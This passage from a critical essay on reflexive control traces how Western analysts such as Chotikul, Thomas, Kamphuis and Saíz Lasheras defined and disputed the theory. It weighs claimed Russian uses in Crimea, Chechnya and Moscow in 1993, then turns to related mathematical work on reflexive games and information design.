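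Her standard of evidence is lowest in a passage on psychic research. Citing *The Mind Race*, a book by Russell Targ and Keith Harary, she warns of Soviet attempts to change people's feelings and behaviour from a distance by psychic means, and calls this a highly developed form of reflexive control. But in the Lefebvres' scheme an opponent decides by weighing evidence, a process that telepathy would bypass.

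Chotikul's best argument is that trying to make reflexive control a science is useful even if it can never become one. She accepts that it may be impossible to reduce human thought to exact quantities, as some critics would say. But she argues that the attempt forces planners to study how the enemy reasons and to think through moves and countermoves, which she believed Americans had seldom done in war or diplomacy. This argument does not depend on psychics or secrecy. She also wanted the United States to adapt the method for its own use, within the limits of American ethics.

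This is persuasive as advice. A planner who asks why the enemy commander might want to hold a particular hill will sometimes see a danger that they would miss by counting tanks. But a planner could learn this habit from chess or a good intelligence officer, without Lefebvre's notation, and the habit's usefulness does not show that the Soviet Union was ahead.

### Other readers

The distribution list for Chotikul's study covers 49 copies. Twenty went to James Taylor, a professor at the school who wrote about Soviet command and control, ten to the test force, five to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio and one to the Army's operations staff. The list does not show that anyone acted on the study. Some Americans were interested in reflexive control before the Lefebvres' report. Chotikul quotes William Burhans, who had recommended it to American readers in the *Journal of Electronic Defense*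 in October 1983. The CIA also had a copy of UC Irvine's press release on file, though the release is about the ethics book.

Clifford Reid wrote a chapter on reflexive control for the 1987 book *Soviet Strategic Deception*. One of the book's editors, Brian Dailey, is probably the Professor Brian Dailey at the Naval Postgraduate School who was on Chotikul's list. Reid may therefore have had easy access to the Lefebvres' report, but his chapter is not confirmed to cite it.

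Umpleby came to Lefebvre through cybernetics, not military research. *Reflections on Russian and American Conversations on Cybernetics and Systems Theory* (Umpleby, 2017) dates the American–Soviet scientific meetings to 1985 and 1988. Umpleby's list of *Papers* (2017) includes a 1987 paper on the policy implications of Lefebvre's ethical theory. In his recollections of Lefebvre, Umpleby cites *Algebra of Conscience* but not the 1984 report, although he sometimes calls the ethical theory "reflexive control". He also says that both governments used Lefebvre's theory at the highest levels while the Soviet Union was breaking up, but he names no official or document.

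Chotikul saw the ethical theory as a reason to distrust Soviet friendliness, while Umpleby thought it could help the two sides reach agreements. Umpleby writes that Western negotiators look for points on which both sides can agree, while Soviet negotiators issued ultimatums about what they would never accept, and the agreement consisted of whatever the ultimatums did not rule out.

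## How Western studies have cited and disputed the theory since 1991

After the Soviet Union broke up, Western readers learned about reflexive control mainly from Timothy Thomas, who worked at the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office and followed Russian military journals. Thomas's 2004 article begins with a definition that appears to come from the Lefebvres' 1984 report. The article does not cite the report, and several later writers credit the definition to Thomas.

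### Two definitions and their sources

Thomas's definition of reflexive control, which describes conveying "specially prepared information" to a partner or an opponent, comes from page 4 of the 1984 report. Chotikul had already quoted it in 1986. Thomas prints it without quotation marks or a note, and adds that the decision the recipient makes is the one "desired by the initiator of the action".

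Thomas may have taken the quotation from the abstract of Chotikul's study, directly or through someone else. The quotation starts with "a means of conveying" in her abstract but with "conveying" in her introduction, and Thomas's version includes "a means of". However, the report itself could also contain those words.

Christian Kamphuis, a Dutch army major, credits the sentence to Thomas in his 2018 KVBK article. He does not read Russian and used Thomas's work instead of the Russian originals. He also mentions the title of the 1984 report, which he found in a 2007 article by V. N. Shemayev and mistook for a book title. The Finnish researchers Katri Pynnöniemi and Minna Jokela also credit Thomas in a 2020 article, which Saíz Lasheras quotes and criticises in *El Reflexive Control, entre la leyenda y la realidad* (2025). The abstract of *Applying Principles of Reflexive Control in Information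 and Cyber Operations* uses nearly the same wording without crediting anyone.

In the other common definition, one side "transmits the reasons or bases for making decisions" to its enemy. Thomas attributes it to Lefebvre, but his source is a manuscript that the Russian theorist Vladimir Lepsky gave him. It is almost certainly a new translation of the 1968 definition in *Algebra of Conflict*, in which one opponent passes grounds to the other. King (2017), in *Reflexive Control and Disinformation in Putin's Wars*, quotes a related passage of that book in Russian. The passage uses *osnovaniya* for what one side hands over. This word can mean grounds, bases or reasons, so "reasons or bases" looks like two translations of the same word. Martínez Pontijas (2020), in *Control reflexivo*, takes this definition from Thomas, and the Ukraine Crisis Media Center correctly dates it to the 1960s.

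Lefebvre therefore helped write both definitions, the first with Smolyan for Soviet readers and the second with Victorina for Americans. Crediting the second to Thomas makes it look like an independent American summary of Russian military practice. Russian officers seem to have stayed closer to the first. In *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory*, Thomas (2019) collects more than a dozen definitions from Russian military publications, none of which mentions a partner.

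| Work | Does it cite the 1984 report? | Where its definitions come from |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas, 2004 | No, in 35 notes | Lepsky's manuscript, Russian officers and one sentence without a source |
| Kamphuis, 2018 | Title only, through Shemayev | Thomas and Shemayev |
| Thomas, 2019 | No, in 56 notes | Russian military journals and a dictionary |
| Saíz Lasheras, 2025 | No | Lefebvre's other works |

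There are exceptions. SOFREP quotes the report at length. Antti Vasara's *Theory of Reflexive Control* (2020), from the Finnish National Defence University, cites pages 144 and 145 for the division into constructive and destructive control. Chotikul cites the same pages for the same point, so the citation alone does not show that Vasara had the report.

### What Russian officers added

Thomas's main contribution was to tell English-speaking readers what Russian officers wrote about reflexive control in the 1990s. In a 1995 article, Major General Ionov grouped the methods under four headings:

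1. Power pressure, such as threats, weapons tests and raising the alert status of troops.
2. False information about the situation, such as mock installations or documents lost on purpose.
3. Influence on the enemy's decision-making algorithm, for example by publishing a distorted doctrine or striking command posts.
4. Changes to the time available for a decision, for example by attacking unexpectedly so that the enemy decides in haste.

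The fourth is a useful addition, because the scheme of map, goal and doctrine does not account for time. A commander with an accurate map and a sensible doctrine can still decide badly if he has only ten minutes. The first and third are too broad to be much use. Power pressure includes officially declaring war, and killing an officer in a strike on his command post does not give him grounds for a decision.

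Ionov was more cautious about results than his long list suggests. He warned that the enemy might discover the operation and respond with one of its own, and that better reconnaissance made this more likely. He also thought a coalition was harder to control than a single state because its members have different aims and ways of thinking.

Colonel S. Leonenko, also writing in 1995, contributed the idea of a "filter", the concepts, knowledge and experience a commander uses to separate true reports from false ones and useful reports from useless ones. He saw finding the filter's weak link as the main task of reflexive control. The idea fills a gap in Lefebvre's notation, which shows X's chosen map becoming Y's map but not why Y would accept it. If Y's staff trusts intercepted radio messages more than prisoners, X should plant its story in radio messages for Y to intercept.

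Captain First Rank F. Chausov returned in 1999 to the guaranteed result, the principle Lefebvre had argued against in the 1960s. He proposed measuring risk as the difference between the result an action guarantees and the result the commander expects from it. In the earlier example of the false radio traffic, the northern attack guarantees 1 kilometre and gains 9 if the enemy moves its reserve, a difference of 8. The slow advance guarantees 4 and would gain 5, a difference of 1. The measure shows how much a plan depends on the enemy behaving as forecast, but not how likely the enemy is to do so. The northern attack therefore scores 8 whether the enemy is gullible or almost certain to see through the trick.

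### Computers as targets

Thomas wrote in 2004 that reflexive control could work against decision-making computers as well as people. Leonenko thought computers could make the method harder to use, because they process data and compare options quickly enough to expose a deception. But he thought they could also make it easier, because they lack human intuition.

Both effects are plausible. Suppose X imitates the radio traffic of an armoured division that does not exist. A program that compares the traffic with satellite pictures of fuel trucks may detect that no fuel is moving, which a tired officer would miss. But if nobody programmed it to check the fuel, it will count the division as real, while an experienced officer might feel that something is wrong.

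Thomas's example is the Kosovo war, in which Yugoslav forces fooled NATO's sensors and NATO fired at fake targets. The definition requires a voluntary decision, so it fits a missile homing in on a decoy poorly. It fits better if NATO's planners counted the decoys as destroyed tanks and chose the next day's targets accordingly.

By 2019 Thomas had stretched the idea of reflexive control further. In 2012, supporters of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny received emails offering instructions for a rally against Putin, and the document they opened installed software that overwrote their files. Thomas counts this as reflexive control and infers that government phishing in general is a form of it. The same reasoning would also cover ordinary phishing, such as fake messages from a bank.

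### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Thomas reports that some Russians believe the United States used reflexive control on them with the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme to build a defence against nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union exhausted its economy by spending heavily to keep up with what the Americans had achieved, or said they had. Some Russians later wondered whether the American concept of information warfare was another attempt to make them waste money.

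For this to be reflexive control, American planners must have chosen Soviet overspending as their aim and presented the programme to bring it about. Thomas cites no such plan. A government that wanted only missile defences would have announced a similar programme, and its rival would have had the same reason to respond.

Thomas's 2019 report calls reflexive control "strictly a Russian concept", which seems to conflict with the missile-defence example. Others apply the term to people who lived long before the theory. OTH Journal's *Drop Zone Reflexive Control* (2017) finds the essence of the method in Nathanael Greene's campaign against Cornwallis in the American Revolutionary War and Ulysses Grant's at Vicksburg in the Civil War. If the term covers Grant's campaign, it means little more than good generalship.

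### Crimea

Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 gave Western officers a new reason to study the theory. Kamphuis argues in detail that Russia used it there. Fewer than 10,000 Russian troops faced about 16,000 Ukrainians with tanks and artillery, yet within three weeks Ukraine gave up all 190 of its bases in Crimea without a shot. Russian soldiers wore no insignia, and Moscow denied that they were Russian. Russia also massed forces on Ukraine's eastern border and held exercises without warning.

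Kamphuis asks whether Russia influenced the Ukrainian and Western governments so that they would decide not to act. He concludes that it did, but his evidence consists of Russia's actions and the outcome. He doesn't show what Russian planners intended or why Kyiv held back.

If Russia removed the soldiers' insignia only to hide who they were, this was ordinary deception. It was reflexive control if planners first chose a decision for Kyiv to make, such as an order not to fire, and then removed the insignia because they expected doubt about the soldiers' identity to lead Kyiv to that decision. The soldiers look the same in both cases, and the evidence that would distinguish them is missing. A Russian planning document could establish the intention, and Ukrainian records could show whether the doubt affected the order. If Kyiv knew who the soldiers were and held back because its army was unready,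 the disguise did not control its decision.

The other measures raise different problems. Trapping Ukrainian soldiers inside their barracks was coercion, because it removed options instead of giving a reason to choose one. The Russian forces on the border were real, and Kyiv had good reason to fear them. Reflexive control can use true information, so the real threat does not refute Kamphuis, but it makes his claim hard to distinguish from the simpler one that Russia deterred Ukraine.

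De Kievit (2023), in *Reflexive Control in the Russo-Ukraine War*, describes using training exercises to cover combat preparations as a classic reflexive control technique. The example given is Zapad-2021, a Russian exercise held the year before the full-scale invasion. The exercise hid preparations, but that is ordinary deception unless planners used it to obtain a particular Ukrainian decision.

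Kamphuis advises NATO's decision-makers to keep asking who benefits from their decisions. This is a sensible precaution but a bad test for reflexive control, because an opponent also benefits from mistakes it did nothing to cause. Martínez Pontijas's account of encounters between Russian and NATO aircraft has a similar problem. After such incidents, Russia offers talks on new rules. Russia may get better rules if NATO accepts, and NATO looks aggressive if it refuses. But if both answers suit Russia, it does not need to control which one NATO gives.

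### The sceptics' case

Saíz Lasheras, of the University of the Basque Country, argues that Western writers have grouped reflexive control with unrelated ideas. One is the "Gerasimov doctrine", a supposed Russian plan for a new kind of war, named after the chief of the General Staff. Mark Galeotti, who coined the name, apologised in 2018 and wrote that no such doctrine exists. The same year, Kamphuis described reflexive control as an essential part of the doctrine.

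Another is "hybrid warfare", a Western term for mixing regular fighting with irregular and non-military methods. Russian authors use the equivalent phrase, *gibridnaya voyna*, but Saíz Lasheras cites the historian Ofer Fridman's finding that the two ideas share little except the name. Pynnöniemi and Jokela had noticed that Russian writers on hybrid war never mention reflexive control, although Thomas's definition of it seemed to them identical to the ideas in that debate. They suggested that the debate might be strategic deception, but admitted that this would be difficult to prove.

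Saíz Lasheras thinks it more likely that these Russian writers leave out reflexive control because they are writing about something else. He quotes Raymond Garthoff, an American expert on the Soviet military, as saying that the Soviets could not risk misleading their own officers just to mislead foreigners. This explanation is better because the definition on page 4 is so broad that almost any discussion of influence would match it, so no conspiracy is needed to explain the match. Under the deception theory, even a failure to mention reflexive control would count as evidence for it.

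He also objects that steering a whole country means predicting a system in which small initial changes can produce very different results, so he does not take reflexive control seriously at that level. He cites a 2018 study for Canada's defence research agency by Keir Giles and colleagues, who found that the method needs many coordinated efforts over a long time and is fairly easy to counter once someone identifies it. They had difficulty separating parts of it from "regular" deception and warned that it is easy to overestimate Russian success. They advised against most uses by Canadian forces, while Kamphuis recommended that the Dutch armed forces and NATO explore using it.

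Saíz Lasheras says that a 2019 article by Konyshev and Parfenov, *Hybrid wars – between myth and reality*, dismantles the claims about the use of reflexive control in Crimea. He praises their arguments but does not set them out, and the article's title mentions only hybrid war. His own article therefore adds little on Crimea beyond the general objections about scale and evidence.

### The case that Russia uses it

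Saíz Lasheras goes too far when he concludes that reflexive control is just a theoretical model similar to game theory. Thomas's 2019 report shows that Russian officers kept discussing it by name in army, navy and General Staff journals. A 2018 dictionary of Russian military terms has several entries for it, one of which defines it as giving an enemy "justification" for a decision. This also weakens Giles's claim, reported by Kamphuis, that Russians had stopped using the phrase and partly replaced it with the American term "perception management".

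Some of these articles make practical proposals. In 2015, V. G. Kazakov and A. N. Kirishin proposed a special staff to study how an opponent makes decisions and send that opponent "information packets", which would either hide a real situation or suggest one that did not exist. Chausov wrote in 2017 that military institutions should train specialists in analysing situations from the opponent's point of view. Both articles are good evidence that officers took the method seriously, and they also suggest that the Russian armed forces did not yet have enough of these specialists.

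Thomas's examples from Ukraine are weaker. He says a 2013 article by V. L. Makhnin is about the conflict there. He then uses its phrase about strangling an enemy in a "friendly" embrace to interpret a truce meeting between Putin and Ukraine's President Poroshenko. But the article appeared in the first issue of 2013, about a year before Russia seized Crimea, so it was Thomas who applied Makhnin's general idea to Ukraine.

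One of the better cases comes from inside Russia in October 1993, when opponents of President Yeltsin were occupying the parliament building in Moscow. According to Thomas's 2004 article, the authorities let demonstrators overrun a police communications post, then broadcast a fake conversation in which two officers discussed storming the building and killing "the Chechen", meaning the speaker of parliament, Ruslan Khasbulatov. Within minutes Khasbulatov and another leader came out and told the crowd to seize the television station, which gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them. Thomas heard this from an interior ministry lieutenant in 1994. Even if the account is accurate, the broadcast might just as easily have made the leaders surrender or stay inside, so the planners may have claimed a lucky result as their aim.

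The closest match to the definition comes from the Second Chechen War. King takes the account from a later book by Thomas, who drew on the memoirs of the Russian general Gennady Troshev. Russian commanders sent false radio messages and planted fake intelligence reports that looked like the Chechens' own analysis. They wanted to convince Chechen fighters in a surrounded city that there was a gap in a minefield. The fighters tried to leave through the supposed gap, and the Russians claimed to have killed about 1,700 of them.

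Here the Russians had a particular decision in mind and prepared information that would lead to it. If Troshev's account is right, this was reflexive control, though he had an obvious interest in telling a story of clever generalship. It was also ordinary military deception, done well. Troshev does not mention Lefebvre's notation or anything else that a competent officer could not have thought of without the theory.

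### Recent reviews and the mathematics

De Goeij's *Reflexive Control: Influencing Strategic Behavior* (2023) reviewed the literature for the US Army War College journal *Parameters*. She writes that decision-makers can use reflexive control to change another side's perceptions of its "utility sets", roughly how much it values the possible outcomes. The false radio traffic did this when it changed the numbers in the enemy's table. De Goeij wants to use elements of the theory to structure the analysis of strategic behaviour, with a nonlinear approach that does not expect effects to be proportional to their causes. This is compatible with Saíz Lasheras's objection about scale, because a theory can help analysts ask what an opponent values without enabling anyone to steer a country.

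Other recent work assumes that Russia uses reflexive control. *Refleksiivinen kontrolli*, a systematic review of research in English and Finnish, states that Russia still uses the method. *The Russian Reflective Control* (Lopes, 2025), an article from the Brazilian Army's staff school, presents the theory as the basis on which Russia governs its actions. More studies of this kind add little evidence if they rely on the same few sources, as Kamphuis relied on Thomas.

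The mathematical side of the subject has developed separately. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) compares Western and Russian research on designing rules and incentives. It lists reflexive control among the topics of a 2003 work on "reflexive games" by D. A. Novikov and A. G. Chkhartishvili, and pairs that work with Western models of what players believe about one another's beliefs. This supports Saíz Lasheras's point that the theory has a place in scientific research far removed from the debate about hybrid war.

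The survey also pairs a 2013 book by the same two authors with information design, a branch of economics about choosing what others learn in order to influence what they do. In an invented example, Y thinks there is a 30 percent chance that X's army is strong, and will retreat only if that chance reaches 50 percent. X announces that it will hold a parade every time it is strong and three times in seven when it is weak. The chance of a parade is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7, or 60 percent, and half of all parades come from a strong army. Y therefore retreats whenever it sees a parade, which is 60 percent of the time, even though it knows X's rule and reasons correctly. If X paraded only when strong, Y would retreat 30 percent of the time.

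Lefebvre's propagandists had to hide their influence, but X has told Y exactly what it is doing and needs Y to trust that it will keep to the rule. Whenever X is weak, it will be tempted to hold a parade anyway. If Y expects that, Y learns nothing from parades and never retreats.
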